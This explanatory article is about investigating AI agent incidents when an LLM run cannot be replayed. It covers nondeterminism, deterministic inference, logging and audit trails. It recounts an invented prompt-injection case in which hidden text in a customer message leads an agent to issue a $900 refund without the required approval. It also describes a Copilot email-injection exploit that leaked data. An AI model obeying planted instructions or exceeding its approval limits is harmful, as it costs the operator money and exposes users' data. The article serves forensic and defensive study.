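# Investigating AI incidents when the system's reasoning cannot be replayed

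## What can be examined when an AI's reasoning cannot be replayed

AI incident investigation, also known as AI forensics, seeks to establish what an AI system did when it caused harm, why it did so, and who is responsible. Much of its method comes from computer forensics, where an examiner can copy a disk and return to the copy as often as necessary. Systems built on large language models are harder to re-examine because the same request can lead to different actions each time the system runs, and the computation behind the original output is usually gone by the time anyone complains.

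An invented case illustrates what investigators can still examine. A company uses an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that can act, to answer customer messages. One customer's message contains hidden instructions to refund the order in full. The agent (1) reads the message, (2) looks up the order, (3) decides on a full refund, (4) calls the company's refund tool for $900 and (5) confirms the refund to the customer. The agent's prompt, meaning its written instructions, requires human approval for refunds above $200, but the refund tool accepts any amount.

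The company will want to know what happened, whether the hidden text caused it or the agent might have done the same thing anyway, what should have stopped the payment, and who is responsible for the $900. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from similar questions about an agent that emails out information it should have kept private, and argue that most deployed agents leave too little evidence to answer them with confidence.

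Security researchers call the trick in the example a prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a real exploit in which testers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

### How the agent produces an action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. If the pick is partly random, it is called sampling. Because each token becomes input for the ones after it, a different pick early on can change the rest of the run.

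Temperature is the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being chosen, while a low one keeps the output close to the most probable wording. Anthropic warns developers that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero.

The context is the full text that a model receives for one call. In the refund case, it contains the company's instructions, the customer's message with its hidden text, and later the order record. The model receives all of this as tokens, the customer's words as well as the company's, which makes prompt injection possible.

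To act, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that other software executes. Here the call would contain the name of the refund tool, an order number and the amount. This kind of agent chooses when to call a tool, which tool to call and what arguments to pass, as *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains, and the tool's result then enters the context and affects later actions.

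The scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that builds the context, reads the output and executes the tool calls. Faults there can look like faults of the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages. An investigator who has the scaffolding code can read and test it like any other software.

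A guardrail is a check outside the model's judgement that can block, change or escalate an input, output or action. Code in the refund tool that rejected amounts above $200 without an approval number would be a guardrail. The approval rule in the prompt is not one, because it has an effect only if the model follows it. The company in the example may well have believed that it had a $200 limit, when it had only an instruction in the prompt.

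Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem before the answer or action. The trace could help explain why the agent paid, but the company may never get to read it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, states that reasoning tokens are not visible through its programming interface. Developers can request a summary, or an encrypted copy to pass back in later requests. They also get a count of the reasoning tokens, which made up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in one of the guide's sample responses. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for Claude, in which the readable "thinking" text is a summary and the full reasoning is included only in encrypted form. Even a complete reasoning trace would be text that the model generated, not a recording of the computation that chose $900.

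### Three meanings of "replay"

Whether anyone can replay the refund depends on whether they mean reading back the record of the run, generating the run again, or recovering the computation inside the model.

The easiest method is reading back, in which an investigator goes through the trace, the stored record of inputs, context, model outputs, tool calls and results, with their times. Nothing is rerun, so anyone who holds the trace can read it repeatedly without the results changing. But the company must have kept a trace, and the trace is only as good as what the company recorded.

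Some tools rerun the surrounding software using the model's recorded responses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) documents an open-source recorder for agents that separates inspecting a record from rerunning the software. Three of its five replay modes only inspect the record. A "mocked" mode reruns the recorded command with stored responses from the model and supported tools. By default, it stops with an error if the software makes a request that has no recorded response. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) tested the same idea on six recorded failures. Its full replays made no model calls and were bit-for-bit identical across 20 repetitions.

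That repeatability is impressive, but it applies only to the ordinary software. The model's part is played back from a recording, and in the *Chronicle* benchmark the model was simulated from the start. In the refund case, such a replay could show that the scaffolding always passes a $900 tool call to the refund tool without any check, but not why the model wrote 900.

An investigator can generate the run again by sending the saved context to the model and letting it produce new tokens. This is replay in the strict sense: running a recorded case again in the hope of getting the same behaviour. A company that uses a hosted model can usually try this if it saved the context and the provider still offers the same version of the model. The result is a second run, which is, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili puts it, "a new experiment, not a reproduction."

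Repeated runs can reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs, most of them with tools, of models on two invented financial tasks. On a task about repairing faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same recorded decision in all three trials on 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three trials ended in "quarantine", but only one included a call to escalate the matter to a human. The 84% figure may slightly overstate the model's consistency, because the test software filled in "quarantine" when it could not find a valid decision in the output, and the logs do not show where that happened.

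A rerun of the refund case that again pays $900 would not prove that the agent took the same route the first time, and a rerun that stops to ask for approval would not clear it. Khatchadourian considers a system that returns one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The chance that *k* independent trials all agree is 0.9^*k* + 0.1^*k*, which is 73% for three trials and still about 43% for eight. An agent that makes a bad refund in one of every ten runs could therefore easily make none in three reruns. The sensible response is to resample, which means running the system many times from a recorded point to estimate how often each outcome follows. Resampling measures the system's tendency rather than reproducing the original run.

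The result of a rerun also depends on what the tools return. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, and the order record may have changed since the incident (for example, it now shows a refund). In a controlled replay, the investigator supplies the original tool responses. Khatchadourian points out that a fixed list of responses is not enough, because the agent may make a request it did not make the first time.

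Recovering the computation inside the model is the hardest of the three operations. While a model generates text, its intermediate values sit in the memory of specialised chips. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) rank this memory as the most short-lived evidence in an AI system, because it may be overwritten during a request or between requests. They consider recovering it "largely aspirational" with current tools, and doing so usually requires instruments installed before the incident. Anyone who holds the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) can instead feed the recorded tokens back through the same model and recalculate its probabilities and internal values, without generating new text. The provider can do this, as can a company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, but a company that rents a hosted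 model generally cannot.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs and rerun the parts it controls. The provider can examine the weights and the data used to train them. An outside regulator starts with little more than the reported outputs, and learns during the inquiry that the provider has already updated the model. Replaying the incident therefore means something different for each of the three. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for tracing harm in groups of agents, reaches the compatible conclusion that evidence can be exact where the whole system is replayable, but weakens to statistical corroboration with hosted models that vary from run to run.

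For many purposes, investigators do not need the model's internal computation. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that, in business processes that include a language model, an organisation can trace a result if it retains the input, the documents and outside systems involved, the check that a person or system performed before accepting the result, and the state that followed. Nian and colleagues likewise treat the actions that matter under a policy, such as tool calls and approvals, as the unit of an audit, and leave out the model's hidden states. In the refund case, four of the five steps can leave a record outside the model. Investigators infer the remaining step, the decision in step 3, from the tool call that followed, and they will disagree mainly about what caused that decision.

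### The causal chain and the structural chain

Two chains led to the lost $900, and investigating them requires different evidence. The causal chain is the sequence of events in this run, from the hidden text to the payment. The structural chain is the set of earlier decisions about design, testing, guardrails, permissions and oversight that made the harm possible. Some of those decisions may have been made months before the customer's message.

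| Event in the run (causal chain) | Earlier decisions to examine (structural chain) |
|---|---|
| The agent reads the message, including its hidden text | How the scaffolding prepares messages, and whether it removes text that a person cannot see |
| The agent looks up the order | Which customer records the agent may open |
| The agent decides on a full refund | Which model the company chose, why the approval rule stands only in the prompt, and whether anyone tested the agent with hidden instructions |
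| The agent calls the refund tool for $900 | Why the tool accepts any amount, and who gave the agent permission to use it |
| The agent confirms the refund | Whether a person reviews large refunds, and how soon |

Investigators can often be most certain about the structural column. If the tool had rejected amounts above $200 without an approval, the payment would have failed whatever the model generated. An investigator can establish this from the tool's code and its configuration on the day of the incident, without a theory of what the model was "thinking".

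But the structural chain cannot explain why the agent paid this customer. The tool accepted any amount on every other day too, presumably without the agent issuing a $900 refund each time. The structural chain also cannot show whether the hidden text caused the refund, since an agent might give full refunds to customers who just complain loudly. Those are questions about the causal chain, and when nobody can reproduce the original run, the answers will mostly be probabilities.

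Investigators in other industries have long traced accidents to both immediate and remote causes. In aviation, they use a four-level scheme that starts at an unsafe act and goes back through its preconditions and supervision to the influence of the organisation. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents. They sort causes into system factors (such as training and scaffolding), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent receives) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent takes in information, understands it, decides or acts). In their framework, cognitive errors are closest to the harm but arise from the other two kinds of factors.

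The categories used by Ezell and colleagues do not exactly match the two chains. They class both hidden text in a message and a tool with excessive permissions as contextual factors, and they admit that the borders between categories can blur. In the refund case, the hidden text is an event in the run, while the permissions belong to the structural chain because someone at the company chose them long before. Sorting factors by time is useful when investigators examine people's roles, because the structural chain consists of choices that someone could have made differently.

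### Investigations, audits and monitoring

An investigation of the refund overlaps with pre-deployment auditing, which examines a system before customers use it, and with live monitoring, which tracks the system while it works, mainly so that its operators can keep it running well. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensics from both because it begins after an incident, its findings have to withstand challenge from a court, a regulator or the other side in a contract dispute, and the investigator rarely has access to everything.

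The terms are not settled. Nian and colleagues use "auditing" for reconstructing behaviour from evidence after the fact, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun would call forensics. The two papers agree on how much timing limits what anyone can learn. Nian and colleagues explain that before deployment, an examiner can inspect code and settings but cannot see what the system will do. During a run, software can watch and block actions, but only inside the part of the system it covers. Afterwards, an investigator can combine surviving evidence from many places but cannot recreate evidence that nobody captured.

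An auditor who read the refund tool's code before the incident could have found the missing limit, and a monitor could have held the $900 payment for approval. An investigator starts work after the payment and depends heavily on the records the auditor and the monitor left. A test report from before launch may show that the company knew about hidden instructions. But if the trace has no place to record approvals, nobody can tell from it whether a person approved the payment.

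### The origins of AI forensics

In *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (December 2019), Ibrahim Baggili and Vahid Behzadan of the University of New Haven gave AI forensics its first working definition, as a branch of digital forensics concerned with evidence about failures in AI systems. They wanted it to answer five questions, nearly all of which the refund case raises: what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether malicious actions caused it, which parties were responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it took place.

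They also considered how such evidence would be used in court. Under the American rules they cite, judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested, has a known error rate, has passed peer review and is accepted by the relevant scientists. They grouped the evidence by whether it is found in the training, the underlying hardware and software, the application around the model, or the model itself. The first challenge they listed was that nobody could fully explain how complex models reach their outputs. They suggested that simpler abstractions of the decision process might have to suffice.

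The 2019 scheme came before agents like the refund agent were common. Dehghantanha and Homayoun still find it useful as a map, but note that it focuses on the model and contains little about stores of retrieved documents or records of an agent's actions. In the years after 2019, other researchers looked for evidence in particular products, including the ChatGPT mobile app and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents. Ezell and colleagues published their account of agent incidents in 2025.

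In the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can send emails, control a browser and work with local files. They performed one action at a time, saved an image of the disk after each, and compared successive images to see which files had changed. The session transcripts were the richest source, containing the conversation, tool calls and reasoning traces. Their method relies on actions leaving predictable traces, but they also found that identical inputs may leave different traces because a language model chooses the tools. They see the central question in such cases as how to distinguish what the agent did from what its user requested, knew or intended.

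Investigators still have no agreed procedures. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their workflow as an initial framework and have not yet tested it on a body of real cases. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, argue that the founding definition needs revising because it covers only failures, which leaves out systems that worked properly while someone used them to commit a crime. The refund tool raises the same problem, since it paid out exactly as its builders designed it to. To cover such systems, the *FALC* catalogue of evidence includes policies, risk assessments, test procedures and results, audit findings and version histories. The paper deliberately puts the stages of a system's life in no fixed order, so that someone investigating a harm in daily use will also look for records of the system's design and testing.

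## Why the same request can produce a different run

If the company sends the same customer message to its refund agent again, the agent might pay another $900, or it might stop and ask for approval. Random token sampling is the best-known reason for such differences, but there are several others, and an investigator must control all of them at once to repeat the run.

### The agent as a loop

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a loop from state to output, action, observation and new state:

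*S* → *Y* → *A* → *O* → *S*′

The state *S* is everything available to the system at the start of a round: the user's goal, the conversation so far, any memory or retrieved documents, the list of tools, and the condition of the outside world, including the order database and the clock. The scaffolding turns part of this state into a context, and the model generates an output *Y* from that context. The scaffolding parses the output into an action *A*, such as a tool call. The outside world returns an observation *O*, which becomes part of the new state *S*′.

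The refund run goes around this loop three times. In the first round, the model receives the customer's message and writes a call to look up the order, and the observation is the order record. In the second round, with the order record in its context, the model writes the refund call for $900. In the third round, it produces the confirmation. If the first round had ended in a question to the customer instead, the second would have started from a different state, and the model might never have written a refund call.

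Variation can enter this loop in five places. The table applies Hydari and Iqbal's typology to the refund case.

| Where variation enters | What could differ on a second run | What an investigator would have to freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws a token that leads to an approval request instead of a refund | The model, the context, the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator |
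| Model serving | The server is busier, so the token probabilities are very slightly different | The model version, hardware, numerical software and the way the server groups requests |
| Context construction | The scaffolding retrieves a newer refund policy | The exact context, including retrieved documents, memory and the tool list |
| Parsing and retries | A malformed tool call leads to a retry, and the retry goes differently | The parser, the validation rules, the retry limits and the timing |
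| The outside world | The order record now shows a refund | The original tool responses, or a snapshot of the database and clock |

Sampling is the easiest of these to describe exactly. The model gives each possible next token a raw score *z*, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Hydari and Iqbal use the example of a toy support agent with four possible next moves, each treated as a single token. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At a temperature of 1, these scores give probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so more than a third of runs would not begin with a lookup. Halving the temperature raises the chance of a lookup to 87%, and doubling it lowers the chance to 45%.

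The software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from a starting value called the seed. The same seed, applied to the same probabilities in the same order, selects the same tokens. Sampling alone therefore does not prevent investigators from repeating a run, provided someone recorded the seed. A known seed can also help an outsider check which model a provider used. But the seed controls only the draws, so a rerun can still differ if a tool times out or the order record has changed.

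Some of the variation in the outer layers has ordinary causes. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the infotainment systems in cars. Its developers ran six test scenarios five times each with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Within each scenario, all the runs that produced a verdict agreed. Most of the variation came from runs that reached a limit on retries or steps and ended in an error. Someone who looked only at the final status might have blamed the model's judgement for this variation.

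Holding the conditions of a run fixed makes it much more likely to repeat. *ContractBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents, replaced the real clock with a virtual one, seeded every random element, fixed the model versions and set the temperature to zero. Of 733 combinations of model and task, 86.6% then repeated perfectly over three runs, and most of the remaining variation was on a few tasks where timing mattered. Three runs can miss rare differences, so the true share of fully repeatable combinations is probably lower.

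### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, yet outputs still vary, as Anthropic warns developers. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, reports six runs of the same 1,540 questions at temperature zero on a system built on GPT-4o-mini. The best and worst runs differed by 13 correct answers. That range is small, but more answers than that may have changed between runs, because newly wrong answers can offset newly right ones in the total.

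*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports that over three runs of a database benchmark, a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93% of tasks, compared with 78% to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. The paper attributes variation that remains at temperature zero with a fixed seed to factors on the provider's side, including how the provider groups requests and spreads them across machines.

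The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 10^20 to 0.1 and then subtracting 10^20 should give 0.1, but the computer returns 0 because the 0.1 is lost when it rounds the first sum. If it subtracts the two large numbers from each other first, it gets 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in different orders produced 102 different totals, all close to zero.

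Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. This is a common explanation for why the order of addition changes from one run to the next, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that it is mostly wrong for language models. The low-level routines that compute a model's output, known as kernels, hardly ever add numbers in the order the cores finish. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same bits each time.

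A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, because that is far faster than handling them one at a time. The batch changes from run to run, and the server's kernels divide up the additions according to its size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two processors and four numbers to add. If the batch contains one request, the processors share it and compute (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If it contains four requests, each processor takes whole requests and adds *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right. The two sums can differ in their last digits.

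The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Their presence changes the order of the additions used to process the refund request, though their text does not leak into it. From the operator's side, the server may be deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs. But a single customer cannot control the other requests or find out what they were.

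Differences in the last digits usually have no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can reverse their order. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 completions placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and later differences produced the rest of the 80. When the company switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

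Both birthplaces are correct, and much of this variation is only in wording. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the variation changes the final answer. It tested a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load, again without sampling. The load changed the text on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33, or 2.5%. With Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text on 484 and the answer on 16. Nobody has measured the equivalent for refund decisions, but at a company that handles thousands of messages a day, even a 1% rate would mean a fair number of customers whose refund depended on how busy the server was.

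### Deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers can make inference, the running of a trained model, deterministic if they accept some loss of speed. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. With its default settings, vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. An improved kernel for attention, the step that combines information from different tokens, cut this to 42 seconds.

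vLLM and its rival SGLang have since added deterministic modes. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that SGLang's mode lost 24% to 36% of throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, on large offline jobs. Mixed traffic was worse. When one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, all 11 had to go through the slower kernels and throughput fell by 56%.

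LLM-42 does extra work only for requests that ask for determinism. It generates tokens the fast way, then passes a fixed-size window of them through the model again, with the additions always in the same order. If a token does not match, the system replaces it and regenerates everything after it. The user receives only tokens that have passed the check. When one request in 11 asked for determinism, throughput stayed within 3% of normal.

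Zhao and colleagues' system, CORUN, keeps most of the fast kernels and instead makes every batch the same shape. It processes each prompt separately, then pads every generation step to a fixed number of places (256 in their tests), even when there are too few requests to fill them. They prove that a request's tokens do not depend on the other requests in the batch, its position in the batch or the order of arrival, as long as the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips stay the same. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, though usually lower than with standard settings. The padding wastes computation on a quiet server, so CORUN suits big overnight jobs better than a customer service desk. With a single active request and more than 64 places, it was slower than the batch-invariant mode.

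Existing deterministic modes can also fail to produce identical results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) requires that the same prompt and sampler state, with a fixed model and configuration, produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position in the output. It tested vLLM and SGLang by varying batch size and other conditions, such as splitting a long prompt into chunks or reusing stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed in every category with Gemma 3 4B. Even in the batch test, one of vLLM's batch-invariant configurations matched on only 193 of 296 comparisons.

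Vosti, an engine built to meet the standard, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Automated proof tools also verified its scheduling and kernels, although the proof assumes that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant configurations, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes or either program's default settings.

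One of the tests is relevant to recomputation, which means recalculating a model's probabilities from recorded tokens. Qin and colleagues had an engine generate a response, then fed the prompt and response back in and compared the two sets of scores. With Llama 3.1 8B on standard vLLM, the scores were bit-for-bit identical at only 53 of 384 positions. Such differences are usually small, so recomputation should still give a good estimate of how probable the "900" in the refund call was, but it will not be exact unless the engine was designed for it.

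The slowdown from making a model's output deterministic is shrinking quickly. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the system switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control this switching. Tuned for each level of load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard settings on two models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. They also adapted LLM-42 to run alongside Detent. In live serving, LLM-42's median response times were at least 15% longer than Detent's, even when LLM-42 made only 2% of requests deterministic. Detent's guarantee applies to one deployment with one set of fixed values. Different values can produce different text, so an investigator would need a record of them as well as the prompt.

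Providers of hosted models generally give customers much less assurance that outputs will repeat. OpenAI documents a seed setting that makes a "best effort" to repeat outputs, and a "system fingerprint" that changes when the company alters its infrastructure. If the request, seed and fingerprint all match, OpenAI says the outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which offers the same feature on its Azure service, warns that some variability is "not uncommon" even when seeds and fingerprints match. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

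Even these controls may be disappearing. According to OpenRouter, which gives developers access to models from many companies, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so setting it to zero has no effect. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the setting is deprecated in the older one.

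Gond and colleagues wrote in 2026 that deterministic inference was largely confined to debugging and verification. Some providers use it internally. For example, Qin and colleagues note that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software it uses to train DeepSeek-V4. A provider may therefore be able to repeat runs that its customers cannot. A company that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can switch on a deterministic mode if it accepts slower answers.

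But the company has to turn on a deterministic mode before the incident. Suppose the original answer about Feynman was one of the eight that gave "New York City". A deterministic engine might return "Queens, New York" 1,000 times out of 1,000, but that agreement would be no evidence about the original answer. Similarly, the company could turn on a deterministic mode after the complaint, watch the refund agent ask for approval 1,000 times in a row, and wrongly conclude that it could never have paid the $900 without approval.

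### How small differences grow

Hydari and Iqbal explain that variation compounds through two loops, one inside the other. Gond and colleagues measured the effect of the inner loop, which generates tokens, by having Llama 3.1 8B produce 350 responses one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a response typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no further stretch in common after it. A long reasoning trace provides more tokens in which the output can diverge before the agent takes any action.

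The outer loop is the agent's, where a few different tokens can turn a refund into an escalation.

Even when each decision is very likely to repeat, a long run may not. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in a run, and each has a 0.97 chance of repeating if all the earlier ones have repeated. The chance that the whole run repeats is 0.97^20, or about 54%, so nearly half of all reruns would differ somewhere. A run of five such decisions would repeat about 86% of the time. For a 20-decision run to repeat 95% of the time, each decision would need to repeat about 99.7% of the time.

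This is the chance of repeating the route. The outcome may well be more stable, as it was for Khatchadourian's financial agents.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's behavior varies when it repeats the same task. Six models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, each ran 19 tasks ten times at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same response to the same call, so none of the differences came from the outside world. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools called and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. The final messages to the user matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Vague instructions lowered the similarity of arguments to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for well-specified tasks.

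When two runs diverged, 60% of the time they did so within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most of the variation by checking only those steps. But the tasks were short, and even the hard ones averaged only about three tool calls, so most of the opportunities to diverge came early. The same may not be true of an agent that works for hours.

Yagubyan also found that runs with unusual tool sequences failed more often, while differences in arguments had no clear relationship with failure, and so calls such differences benign. That may be true of a difference between "Alice" and "alice" in a search box. But in the refund case, the amount is an argument. A run that pays $90 and a run that pays $900 have the same tool sequence, so a consistency score based on that sequence would show no difference between them.

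### Whether the record must determine the outcome

If nobody can be sure of repeating a run, it may not be possible to audit it. In *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade*, Kumar argues that the preserved record must uniquely determine the result, a strict requirement called record-determinism. Kumar's reason is that regulators, courts and auditors may need to reproduce a specific decision, verify how the system made it, and challenge it using only the information that existed at the time. The system may use chance, but only if the record captures every source of randomness.

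To meet this standard on an ordinary server, the record would have to capture how the server grouped requests at each step, as well as the seed. A customer of a hosted model never sees that grouping, so record-determinism, taken literally, would disqualify almost any agent built on a hosted model, including the refund agent.

If the same record can lead to either a payment or an approval request, a company under investigation could rerun the case until it got the result it wanted and show the investigator only that one. If the agent refused a customer's refund, the customer could not learn from a rerun whether the company's rules really led to the refusal.

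But an auditor can establish what the system decided without rerunning it. The agent paid $900 once, and the tool call, the payment record and the confirmation can show that. If the record includes those outputs, it fixes the outcome in the ordinary sense that only one outcome is compatible with it. Record-determinism excludes the refund agent only if the "record" contains just the inputs and the auditor has to derive the decision from them.

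An auditor can show that a clerk broke a payment rule without replaying the clerk's reasoning, which nobody can do. It is enough to show that the clerk paid $900, that the limit was $200 and that no manager signed. The same kind of evidence would show that the refund agent broke the rule in its prompt.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the context as the scaffolding constructed it, the model's output, the action parsed from it, the tool call and its result, any validation, retries and guardrail decisions, and the change of state that followed. With such a log, an investigator could tell whether the model wrote "900" or whether it wrote "90.0" and a faulty parser dropped the decimal point. They also recommend seeded or deterministic runs after an incident as controls to help isolate the source of a difference.

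Even if investigators could repeat a run exactly, that would not by itself show why the system acted as it did. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned only zeros would be perfectly deterministic. A deterministic refund agent might pay $900 every time it received the customer's message, and the investigator would still not know whether the hidden text was the reason.

Record-determinism matters more when the dispute is about why the agent paid. Kumar distinguishes audits that replay a decision from statistical audits, which look at many cases. With a hosted model, investigators mostly have to use statistical audits to study the cause, so they rely more on the log of the original run. If a system is repeatable, an outsider can expose a falsified log by running the case again and getting a different result. With the refund agent, a different result might be due to a false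 entry or just to a busier server, so the investigator also has to ask who wrote the log and who could have changed it.

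## Which records must exist, and who can reach them

When the company looks into the $900 refund, it has only the records that someone chose to keep. Ezell and colleagues say that investigators of an agent incident need activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools. An activity log should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, parsers and any other model that checks the agent's answers. Otherwise investigators may not be able to tell which component went wrong. The table applies this list to the refund case.

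| Type | Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log | System prompt | What did the company tell the agent about refunds above $200? |
| Activity log | Customer's message, as the model received it | Did the hidden instructions reach the model? |
| Activity log | Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding | Did a filter miss the hidden text, or a parser change the amount? |
| Activity log | Model outputs and tool calls | What did the model ask the refund tool to do? |
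| Activity log | Reasoning trace or summary | Does it mention the hidden instructions or the approval rule? |
| Activity log | Times and identifiers | Which events belong to this run, and in what order? |
| System documentation | Model version and settings | What would investigators have to run to test the agent again? |
| System documentation | Change logs | Did anyone alter the model, prompt or code shortly before the refund? |
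| Tool information | Tool version, functions and permissions | What amounts did the tool accept, and whose credentials did it use? |
| Tool information | Tool state and errors | What did the order record contain before and after the payment? |

Ezell and colleagues also match each item to the kinds of cause it could reveal. Reasoning traces, model outputs and log metadata can point to causes of any kind, while tool information can point only to contextual factors, such as excessive permissions. Some tool information is not recorded in the activity log. For example, if an agent works through a browser, a log of screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data policy in an earlier session.

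To explain why the refund tool had no limit, investigators also need a record of the company's decisions. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose recording approvals, waivers and the reasons for them in the same time-ordered trail as technical changes. In their example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank needs to know which model version, prompt template and rollout settings were active and who approved them, but this information is often scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. At the refund company, the decision to put the $200 rule only in the prompt might be recorded in an old email or not at all.

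### A sample record of the refund call

A log can record an action but omit details that investigators need. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but not the query or the data returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant records, nobody can tell from those records whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. The $200 rule depends on the amount and approval fields.

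Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for every action an agent takes. With invented details, and a line for the time and identifiers, the record of the refund call might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and identifiers | 14:02:31 UTC; run 1187, event 9 |
| Intent | The model proposed a refund of $900.00 on order 58213 |
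| Policy evaluation | No check exists for this tool |
| Human approval | None requested |
| Execution | The scaffolding sent the tool order number 58213 and the amount $900.00 |
| Effects | The tool returned "success"; the refundable balance fell from $900 to $0 |
| Context provenance | Fingerprints of the customer's message, the order record and prompt version 14; live system |
| Code provenance | Scaffolding version 3.2, refund tool version 1.8 |
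| Delegation provenance | No other agent asked for the refund |

Intent and execution have separate fields, so a parsing error such as a dropped decimal point would show up as a difference between them. The words "None requested" are also useful, because an empty field could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the recorder failed to log the approval. Nian and colleagues treat this ambiguity as an open problem and suggest that logs may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase of a run.

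The eight fields deliberately leave out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues object that reasoning traces vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log them. Ezell and colleagues would keep them. In the refund case, it seems worth keeping any reasoning summary the provider supplies and allows the company to store, since it might mention the hidden text, but the investigation should not depend on it.

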